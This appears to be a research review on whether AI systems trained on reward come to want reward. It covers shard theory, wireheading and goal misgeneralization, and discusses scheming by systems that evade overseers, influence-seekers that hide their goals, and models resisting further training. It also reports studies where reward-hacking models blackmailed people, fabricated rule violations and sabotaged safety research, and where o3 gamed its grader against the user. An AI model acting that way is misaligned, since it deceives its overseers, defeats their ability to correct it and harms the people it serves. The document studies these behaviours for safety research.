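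A program that learns from people's choices can easily make this mistake. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. If people choose each step by considering where it leads, but the program assumes that they care only about the immediate reward, it learns the value of each state and treats all of that value as reward. In the three-state example, a goal worth only slightly more than 1 is then enough for the agent to get stuck, provided the goal is hard to reach.

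Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play video games using reward functions learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program stayed at the top indefinitely. In Private Eye, it paced back and forth below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues see these as cases of the same confusion. However, they have proved only for the three-state example that it leads to the worst possible result, and they expect their exact definition to be too strict for most real systems.

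### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution to the puzzle separates the two roles reward plays in the standard theory. In his view, inborn reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*, and the mind tries to achieve basic value rather than the signals. He compares this to sight, in which we use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but see the tree rather than the light. A drug that produces the signal directly is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

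On this account, the gold is neither a means nor an end for the miser, because every motive aims at basic value. Gold attracts him because past signals made it look valuable, and he should want it less if he learns that those signals were wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less before taking a bite, which could not happen if the doughnut's value were stored. But Allport's patients with phobias often understood where their fear came from and were still afraid. Reflection seems to change some learned values but not others, and the theory would need to explain which.

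Basic value is also hard to identify. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as whatever quantity the mind represents and pursues. He shows that ordinary learning will find it if the signals are right on average, but not if, for example, a person's target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. To decide whether a miser has been misled or is correctly pursuing what he values, we would need to know his target independently of his desires, and the definition gives us no way to do that.

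### What experiments would have to measure

The calculations prove that a simple agent can acquire an end by a known learning rule, and they show when a small attachment changes everything the agent does. They cannot show that any rat or person has such an attachment, because the modeler chooses b. An agent with a b of 0 could save just as much if it expected hard times.

An experimenter could try to measure b by giving some volunteers tokens that each buy one snack, and giving others the same credit as a number on a screen. Both groups would have equal reason to save. If the people with tokens waited longer to spend, this would suggest that holding a token was worth something to them, though some might just find tokens easier to keep track of. The experimenter could then announce that the tokens had expired and charge a few pence to keep one. Anyone who paid would want the token for something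 other than buying snacks. They might want it as a souvenir, so the experimenter should also offer tokens to people who had never used them to buy anything.

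## Arguments about whether an AI trained on reward comes to want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a program trained to get more and more reward need not come to want reward, and much of the later debate is about how far he was right. AI developers write the reward function and the learning rule themselves, so they seem better placed to know what a program wants than an experimenter who has to infer how much a miser likes his coins from what he does. But if Turner is right, they can't conclude that a program wants reward just because they trained it on reward.

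### What one step of training changes

Turner's argument applies to *policy-gradient* training, a model-free method that adjusts the policy directly. The policy takes in an observation and gives each available action a probability. Once the system has acted, a separate program changes the policy's internal numbers:

change = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

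The gradient is the direction to move the numbers to make the action more likely. The reward determines how far they move, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

An AI can be trained on reward without ever observing it. A cleaning robot might have a single adjustable number that starts at 0, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of putting a piece of rubbish in the bin. In the simplest kind of policy, the gradient is 1 minus the current probability. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the first success adds 0.5 to the number, which raises the chance to 62 per cent. The next two successes raise it to 71 and then 76 per cent. The reward is used only to update the number, so the robot never observes it, whereas a rat tastes its food. Designers can also choose to let a system observe its reward.

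*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) illustrates the point with someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would have strengthened that thought, and they might eventually have come to care mainly about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the system must enjoy.

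The essay had claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations came before the action, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. The formula only makes a kind of action more likely in a kind of situation, and many different changes inside a network could do that. He still thinks that training tends to build on concepts the network already uses. For example, someone who runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

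### The robot and the button

Suppose a developer rewards the robot by pressing a button whenever rubbish goes into the bin, and the robot discovers what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again, but its training has given it no interest in that. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason to stay away from the button, because after a few presses it would care about the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing what it cares about. It would then be seeking power without wanting reward.

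The usual argument that AIs will come to want reward is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it must select systems that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume, in effect, that it tries everything. A person who learned like that would try cocaine and end up travelling across the world to get more. Real agents can foresee where some experiments would lead and decide not to try them.

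Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He concedes that people partly fit this description, since most would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave no pleasure. He expects AI systems to develop some interest in reward too, but as a secondary motive.

The update formula shows that a system can earn reward without aiming at it, but not what the system will aim at instead. Turner expected the robot to care about rubbish because it would be dealing with rubbish long before it knew anything about reward. That is plausible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before anyone begins to reward it. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed such systems.

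### Many small values

Pope and Turner developed this picture into *shard theory*. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, describes shards as influences on decisions that are formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. If a person's joke makes a friend smile, for instance, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led the person to tell it and to meet the friend. The person gradually acquires a "friendship" shard, which affects their choices when friends are around or might be. The overview *Shard Theory* describes a research programme that aims to predict, from the pattern of rewards, what values people and AI systems learn.

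An AI that formed values in this way would have many goals instead of one. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) contrasted an AI that coherently and ruthlessly maximises one thing with one that has a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Most people seem closer to the second. Shards would also be independent of reward once training stopped, because nothing would be left to change them.

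Shard theory assumes that people learn most of their brain circuits from scratch, guided by crude inborn rewards. One critic objected that human values are partly heritable. Shard theory could account for this if people inherit different crude rewards and learn different values from them. The objection is stronger against the idea that the inborn part is small, and Byrnes's theory of valence already allows for hundreds of innate drives.

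A more serious objection is that the shards may not survive once a system becomes intelligent enough to think about them. Critics raised it against Turner's proposal for training an AI to care about diamonds. They argued that reward for collecting diamonds would also teach the AI to value glittering things, cut stones or being near diamonds. Training that required intelligence would add other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI would then have to reconcile all these aims, and its concern for diamonds might not survive.

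People face the same difficulty. Most could not kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some could drop a bomb that killed that many. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby. A person who loves mocking political opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it might, on reflection, keep either the pleasure or the unease, and not always the stronger of the two. Those who raise this objection can accept Turner's claim that reward is not the goal, but they deny that we can predict the final goals from what training rewarded, even if we know every reward.

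### Systems that plan for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Some systems clearly do search for reward. For example, a company can have a language model write a hundred answers, score each with a second program that predicts people's ratings, and send the customer the highest-scoring one. The whole system then searches for predicted reward, whether or not the language model itself does.

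AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, compares possible moves by their estimated chance of winning. But its plans cover only positions on the board, so it cannot plan to alter the record of who won. A planner pursues whatever its predictor of reward responds to, which may be the state of the game or the number in the record.

Critics also argued that a model-free method can produce a system that tracks reward. For example, two networks could be trained by policy gradient to choose between two levers. The first receives no information and learns to always choose the left lever, which gives reward. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. The second receives a record of its past rewards, and the rewarded lever switches from time to time during training. After training ends, it may choose the wrong lever about five times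 following a switch and then change over, even though its weights no longer change.

So the training formula alone does not determine whether the finished policy will follow reward. The second network is closer to being a reward-seeker, but it is hard to say that it wants reward, because the levers in this example do nothing except give reward. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the levers another consequence, such as completing a task, and see which consequence the network followed.

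### Wireheading without wanting reward

Another reply is that reward is not the system's goal, but that this doesn't make wireheading unlikely. A real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts in, so its actions could change the sensors, program or memory register that its reward passes through. One policy might aim to make the register hold a large number, and another to make a particular transistor misfire. These are physical outcomes, just as clean floors are, so a policy could aim at them without also having reward as a goal.

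Since such policies can score higher than honest work, a powerful enough training method should find and keep them. How likely that is depends on how powerful the method is, how easy the tampering is, and which kinds of policy the method tends to learn first. On this view, a person's reward circuitry is a rather simple trainer and the rest of the brain is the policy. People usually avoid addiction because the policy predicts what the drug would do and avoids it. Sometimes it fails to predict this, and the reward circuitry then trains the person into addiction.

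Turner's supporters answer that training can only strengthen behaviour a system has tried. If a robot never touches the register, training cannot strengthen that action, however high the score would have been. The critics respond that a training method could plan ahead instead of making small changes to the current policy, and could steer the policy towards things the policy had not predicted would be addictive. The disagreement is therefore partly about which training methods developers will use.

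By 2025, language models were often passing tests in ways their developers had not intended, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. People call this *reward hacking*, and many took it as evidence against Turner. He replied in December that the term covers two things. A system that exploits a flawed test may care about passing tests, pleasing the user or finishing quickly, while one that wants reward for its own sake would try to raise the reward number itself, for example by rewriting the reward function.

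The distinction is sound, but Turner now asks for more evidence than his 2022 definition did. Under that definition, a program that reliably faked its answers to get reward, and passed up chances to solve the problem properly when doing so earned no reward, would be a reward optimizer even if it never touched the scoring system. His new prediction is that ordinary training will not produce a system that prefers getting reward without completing the task in more than 70 per cent of varied cases, does so without instructions to maximise reward, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

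He has also become less confident. He no longer relies on the argument that systems learn about reward too late to aim at it, because language models have the concept from the start. Their training data also includes many stories in which clever AIs crave reward, and they might imitate those AIs.

### An agent whose desires something else edits

Steven Byrnes criticised talk of AI planners "maximising reward" before Turner did. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he splits such a planner into an agent with desires and a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires. If the agent values a situation at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about, without understanding the world or what the desires mean. The two parts together roughly maximise reward, but the agent, which does the planning,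 pursues its desires.

Those desires could include reward, because the editing process might credit the idea of reward if the agent happened to be thinking about it at the right moment. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is a wish for more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one that excludes every other desire. He suspects that almost everyone has the weak drive but almost no one has the strong one.

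One reason an AI trained on reward might not come to want reward is that learning tends to keep crediting whatever first predicted the reward well. A child learns that sweets are good, and only years later that sweets cause certain signals in the brain. By then the idea of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is nothing for learning to change, as in the blocking experiment with lights and sounds. But blocking protects the earlier desire only while the thing desired still predicts reward well. Suppose an AI has learned to value good work at 10, and a careless grader gives good work 0. The prediction error is then −10, and "what the grader accepts" becomes a better predictor of reward than "good work".

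Whether the agent expects the reward may also matter. Byrnes imagines a machine that hands out a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes. Its users want cookies and would gladly raid the machine. He then imagines that someone secretly puts a device in a man's brain and uses it to trigger reward whenever the man looks at wispy clouds. The man would come to like looking at clouds, and learning about the device would not immediately change that. The cleaning robot is more like this man, but a language model that knows how its developers will grade it is more like a user of the cookie machine.

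An agent that understands how training changes its goals may also want to control that process. Byrnes would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if something gradually made him stop loving his children. An AI could feel the same about its own goals and try to stop further training.

### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

The parents of the girl who broke the vase could punish only the lies they noticed. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that AI developers face the same problem. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what a system visibly does and the state of the world, not on what the system is thinking. Almost all rewards in current use are behaviourist. Punishment for lying then looks the same as punishment for getting caught, and he expects a capable AI to learn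 to avoid getting caught. It would *scheme*, meaning it would appear cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave unnoticed.

Good supervision may not be enough to make training favour honesty. Suppose an AI has 1,000 chances to cheat, and its overseers would catch it in 990 of them. Cheating earns a reward of 1 if nobody notices and −10 if somebody does. An AI that never cheats scores 0. An AI that can recognise the 10 cases its overseers would miss, and cheats only then, scores 10, so training favours it. If the AI can't tell the cases apart, each attempt lowers its score by 9.89 on average, and training favours honesty.

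Developers might set traps that tempt the AI to misbehave while they are watching. Byrnes compares this to catching a prisoner each time he tries to escape. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, but he will still leave if a riot leaves the guards dead and the gate open. An AI would likewise learn to recognise traps while still liking the idea of breaking a rule and getting away with it.

A critic in the comments raised the strongest objection, which is that overseers only have to be good enough that the AI can't exploit them systematically. In the calculation above, the 10 missed cases do no harm if the AI can't pick them out, and AI assistants as capable as the system in training might keep it from doing so. The objection seems right to me about what training directly rewards, and it makes Byrnes's conclusion a matter of degree.

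Byrnes replies that even trivial successes may create the wish. A child who enjoys being at the top of a climbing frame may say that he wants to go to outer space. It is easy to keep him out of a rocket, but it would be very hard to stop him from ever enjoying a high place. So the claim is about what an AI would do if it were certain of getting away with it, and it may never be certain. However, plenty of children get away with fibs and don't grow up wanting to commit fraud. Byrnes would attribute this to human social drives, which respond to a person's own thoughts, so someone can feel ashamed of a plan nobody else will ever discover.

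Another objection to that explanation is that a reward based on an AI's thoughts will also sometimes be wrong, so the AI could learn to produce the inner signs of sincerity without being sincere. Byrnes partly agrees and has not yet explained in detail why such rewards would be safer.

Another objection is that developers reward what happened over some limited period, so a plan to take power should appeal to an AI only if it leads to reward within that period. Byrnes answers that people are not limited in this way. His ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, although he has not lived long enough to be rewarded over thirty years. Byrnes's argument is mainly about future systems that learn and plan as brains do. He extends it to language models only if their abilities come to depend mostly on reward rather than on their earlier training on text.

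### Different motives with the same score

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a way to assess each motive a system might have by how much acting on it in training would help that motive survive into the finished system. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 Redwood Research essay by Mallen, sorts the motives that survive best into three families.

When one of the tests in a programming task is wrong, so that only a wrong answer passes, three kinds of AI might give that answer. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward or some other sign that training will keep it, and gives the wrong answer because it scores well. A *schemer* has a long-term goal of almost any kind, such as gathering resources for itself, and gives the wrong answer so that its developers will release it and it can pursue that goal later. The third kind has a mixture of narrower motives, such as liking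 tests to pass and users to be pleased, which together lead to the same answer. Because all three behave alike in training, reward alone can't determine which of them develops, which was also the difficulty with the rats that pressed for a light.

Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies to every task, which may make that goal easier to strengthen. But a schemer must also keep working out that a high score serves its real goal. If that reasoning never changes what it does in training, the reasoning might fade and leave a system that wants a high score for its own sake. The means would then have become an end, much as Gay described, with the original reason forgotten.

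Redwood Research also distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants a high reward for the whole task, while another cares about each action's *return*, the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and the two behave identically. A third kind wants to remain in use and will give up reward to do so. Mallen thinks this *influence-seeker* is the most worrying, because developers who notice and remove systems that openly chase reward may be left with one that hides its goal.

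Mallen has since stressed that the model leaves out how a system might change its motives by reflecting on them, and that this reflection may matter most. A system with a long-term goal has reason to preserve that goal, but one that wants reward on its present task has little reason to preserve that wish. It is also unclear what an AI that wanted reward would do if it gained complete control over how it was scored. Mallen also expects AI systems to influence one another's motives, as people do through culture. His model therefore describes which motives training favours, but a system may end up with different ones.

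### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner had noticed in 2022 that varied training could strengthen an interest in reward. Skill at mazes helps only with mazes, but thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets. A simple mathematical model from March 2026 works out this idea. On each task, a system either reasons about what will score well, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to that task:

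average reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

R is the AI's average reward when it reasons about the score, and L is its average reward when it relies on local skill. While p is small, each training step raises reward-seeking by about p × (R − L) and local skill by about L × (1 − L).

If p is 0.001, R is 0.8 and L is 0.5, these come to 0.0003 and 0.25. Local skill improves far faster and soon reaches 0.8, after which thinking about reward has no advantage. But suppose that learning to seek reward carries over fully to every other task, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 100 tasks, the combined push towards reward-seeking is still only 0.03. With 10,000 it is 3, and reward-seeking takes over before the local skills can catch up. This calculation holds R fixed for simplicity, but R can also improve in the full model. If reward-seeking is rarer at the start, training has to be more varied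 for it to take over.

The model gives a definite reason to expect reward-seeking from systems trained on very many kinds of task, provided its assumptions hold, but they may not. Skills that aren't about reward, such as arithmetic, also carry over from task to task, and the model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader. Its author presents it as a toy model and suggests testing it on small systems in which researchers can measure or set each quantity. Even if the model is right, it can't show whether a system wants reward as an end, because its definition of reward-seeking also covers wanting reward as a means to something else.

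### Observations that would separate the motives

Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training inside a sealed environment, where it can give itself the maximum score. The developers also tell the system that they may not release it if it accepts. A second test would offer the system a task it can do well but give a score only for bad work. The table shows what each motive should lead the system to do if it believes what the developers tell it.

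| What the system wants | Offered the maximum score for no work | Asked to do a job where only bad work scores |
|---|---|---|
| To get the task done | Declines | Does good work |
| A mixture of narrower things | Hard to predict | Does whatever resembles its training |
| A high score now | Accepts | Does bad work |
| To remain in use | Declines if accepting might end its use | Does whatever keeps it in use |
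| A long-term goal of its own | Declines if accepting would harm that goal | Does whatever helps that goal later |

If systems trained in the ordinary way reliably accepted the offer and did the bad work, that would be strong evidence against Turner's expectation. If they declined, he could be right, or they could be influence-seekers or schemers that did not want to reveal themselves. To tell these possibilities apart, developers would have to offer something that helped a long-term goal but required the system to give up its own future use, which is difficult when they don't know the goal. Byrnes's argument predicts misconduct only when the system is sure that nobody will find out, so an openly announced test cannot check it.

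A system may also doubt that the offer is honest. If developers punish it for accepting, it may learn only to disbelieve the next offer. Some reward-seekers might act as though they were still in training even when given strong evidence that they weren't, so telling a system that scoring had ended might not change how it behaves.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may want reward, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how AIs talk in the texts it has read, or treating reward as a means to something else. To test whether reward training alone makes a model want reward, researchers could remove everything about AI and reward from the text it first learns from, then train it on reward in the usual way. If the model still tried to control its own score, it could not have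 got the idea from stories about AIs that do.

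## Experiments on trained AI systems

It is easier to find out what a program has learned to pursue in a small video game than in a language model, because the experimenter knows the game's whole reward function and can move the rewarded object away from everything that used to appear with it.

### A coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the team then moved it to random places, the program still ran skilfully to the end of each level and generally ignored the coin.

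The team calls this *goal misgeneralization*. The system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something that matched the reward only in training. The coin may not have mattered to the program because running right always led to the reward. Noticing the coin would have added nothing, much as the extra sound added nothing for the rats in the blocking experiment.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's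 internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

When Langosco's team put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for the coin, and more variety helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that a program trained with coins only in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

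Training needed more variety in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger area around that corner, but the program kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the program went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way this kind of network learns.

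The experiment closest to the miser's case used a maze with keys and chests. Each key worked once, and the program was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a program that picked up every key it found did well. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures at the top of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

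The program did keep collecting keys after they had stopped serving their original purpose. But an extra key had always been worth having in training, so training had not taught the program which keys were useless. Its pursuit of keys could have been out of date, just as the stored value of a light is out of date once the food it signals has gone bad. It also had no chance to correct itself, because training had stopped. The researchers could have tested how persistent the key collecting was by resuming training in the levels with too many keys and measuring how long it lasted.

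### A program that disagrees with its own stored values

The training method in these experiments has two parts. An *actor* chooses the moves, and a *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. These estimates are stored values. They help correct the actor during training, but the actor does not use them when it plays.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different things in CoinRun. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Its estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, which the researchers then made passable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept going right in all 114 cases, so a prediction based on the critic's values would have been wrong.

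A list of fixed reactions, such as jumping whenever there is a gap ahead, could produce much the same behaviour as a goal of running right, so running right may not be a goal. The team's formal definition addresses this by comparing how probable it is that the behaviour came from an agent pursuing some simple reward with how probable it is that it came from a device with fixed reactions. But they tried the calculation only on paths they had constructed themselves in a small grid. It correctly classified the path that headed efficiently for the wrong square as goal-directed, and the path that wandered at random as not. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in a larger environment.

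### Plans in a network that nobody built to plan

Looking inside the network is another way to find out whether behaviour is more than a set of reactions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The program learned by a model-free method, and its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching ahead.

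The researchers guessed that if the network planned, its memory would record where it was going to push each box. That memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to read the 32 numbers at one square and predict in which direction, if any, the network would next push a box off that square. Another probe predicted the direction from which the network would next step onto the square. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. The information about future moves was therefore already in the network, rather than being computed by the probes.

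When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also changed before the program moved. In one example, the program started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of internal computation, the predicted routes became more accurate.

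A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the team also changed the network's numbers directly. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, in which the program normally took the short one. They then added the pattern that the probe read as "never" to the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for setting off along it.

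| Change to the third layer | Program took the long way | Same test with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way round | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way round | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied a good deal from one random pattern to another, and the effect on box routes was weaker in the first layer (56.2 per cent against 31.5). But when the researchers changed the program's numbers, it carried out the other plan and still solved the puzzle.

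So training on reward alone can produce a system that looks ahead, even when the learning rule doesn't. It is therefore riskier to argue that an AI trained by a model-free method can have only habits. This also complicates Turner's decision to limit his argument to model-free training, because a policy trained this way may still plan.

The plans appear to be about boxes and squares, which fits Turner's expectation that a system will care about the things it deals with. But reward arrives exactly when boxes reach targets, so the experiment can't show whether the program would pursue the reward or the placement of boxes if the two no longer coincided. The layout of this network also suits the puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in one other game, but they leave open whether planning would appear in all kinds of networks and tasks.

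### The same reward with different instructions

Before reward training begins, a language model has already learned a great deal from text, including what people think of cheating. This earlier learning seems to affect what the model learns from the reward.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack, or cheat, on programming tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. When the instructions during training said that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Such an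 instruction is called an *inoculation prompt*.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or copying in the expected answers. The instructions hinted at these tricks, and in some runs also said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost 100 per cent of the time.

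The researchers then tested the models in other situations. In one, a company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned AIs, and the model had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, the model assisted a trading firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate a violation. An automated auditor also put each model through 101 other situations. Models that had learned to cheat without the extra permission had combined misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, where higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat with the permission had lower scores, very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

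Both groups were rewarded for the same behaviour, and both learned it. The difference presumably came from what the behaviour meant in each case. If a model has learned from internet text to associate cheating with bad character, learning to cheat against its instructions may also lead it to pick up other bad traits, whereas cheating with permission is closer to playing a game by unusual rules. Context also changed the effect of a reward, in a loosely similar way, for the children who drew less after working for a prize but not after receiving one as a surprise.

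Other teams have had mixed results with inoculation prompts. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models from the Qwen family cheated almost 100 per cent of the time when their instructions included a sentence encouraging it, and almost never once the researchers removed that sentence. Removing it did not necessarily remove the models' tendency to cheat. An inoculated model that seems well behaved may therefore behave differently when it encounters something that resembles its training instructions.

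### Rewarding only honest answers

If a permissive instruction can make bad behaviour less harmful, an instruction that encourages cheating might spoil good behaviour. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to solve programming problems under instructions that encouraged it to cheat, and collected up to ten of its attempts at each problem. They threw away every solution that cheated, removed the instructions, and trained models on the 146 honest solutions that remained and the reasoning that led to them.

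Training on these examples made GPT-4o more likely to cheat, even though every final answer in them was honest. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated a lot, and the training made them cheat less. But every model still cheated more than it did after ordinary training that left the instructions in place.

The reasoning in the training examples may explain this result. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noticed that one of the tests was wrong. A model trained on them learned to think about the tests even when nobody had told it to, and sometimes acted on those thoughts. Similarly, the girl whose parents praise her for telling the truth might learn to think about lying, and sometimes lie, if she always considered a few lies first.

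One possible objection is that some cheating had slipped through the filter. The team searched by hand and removed two or three cases that the automated judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where recognising cheating didn't require a judge. A reader raised a stronger objection to the post's claim that honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest ones. The models in the dishonest group had trained with the instructions that encouraged cheating still in place, so they may have learned to cheat only when told to. That would make them look more honest in a test without those instructions.

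Turner called the result a win for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another reader pointed out that this mixes up two claims. The first is that models trained to produce text containing reasoning will produce more reasoning like it, which is hardly surprising. The second is that training strengthens the hidden computation behind an answer, which doesn't follow because the network might find an easier way to produce the same words. Turner had withdrawn the second claim as a general rule in 2022, and this experiment doesn't support it. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be more informative, because if cheating still increased, something other than the written reasoning must have caused it.

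The method was also simpler than the reward training that companies use, since the models learned by imitating selected answers. Even so, keeping only honest solutions has much the same effect as giving a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating. Two models could receive that reward for identical answers and still develop different tendencies, as the behavioural selection model would allow.

### Models that think about the grader

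None of this shows that a model wants reward, because a model that cheats on tests may just want the tests to pass. More direct evidence comes from models that think about their *grader*, the automated process that scores what they do.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in March 2026 that partly trained versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what a grader wanted, without any special prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, found that such reasoning became more common during one long training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

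In one example, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but other data in the prompt showed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model decided to disregard the user. In another, it added an unrelated piece of code because a grading file on the computer checked for it. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, but the behaviour was common in tests designed to bring it out. Two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

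The second range is higher than the first, so in some transcripts the model must have acted for the grader's benefit without mentioning it. Anthropic found something similar by monitoring the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, the model showed signs of being aware of a grader that neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using the representation to score well.

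### Changing what a model believes the grader wants

Højmark's team at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted a measure that did not depend on what a model wrote about its motives. A model that is trying to please its grader should behave differently when it believes the grader wants something else.

To change such a belief, they used *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on thousands of invented documents that take some claim for granted. One document might be a script for a programming tutorial that mentions in passing that OpenAI's graders give higher scores to code with double quotation marks. Another might be a company style guide stating that users prefer single quotation marks. The documents describe what graders and users like, but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then copy that AI. The team could have put the claim in the model's instructions,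 but a capable model might not believe it or might recognise it as a test.

Changing only the belief about the grader turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore put the two in conflict. They made two copies of the same model, trained one on documents in which the grader wants double marks and users want single ones, and trained the other on the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

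gap = rate of double marks when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants single marks

If the first copy uses double marks 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in favour of the grader. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. The team ran the same test on two other programming style choices. They also tested the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, which they expected to have the least influence on the models.

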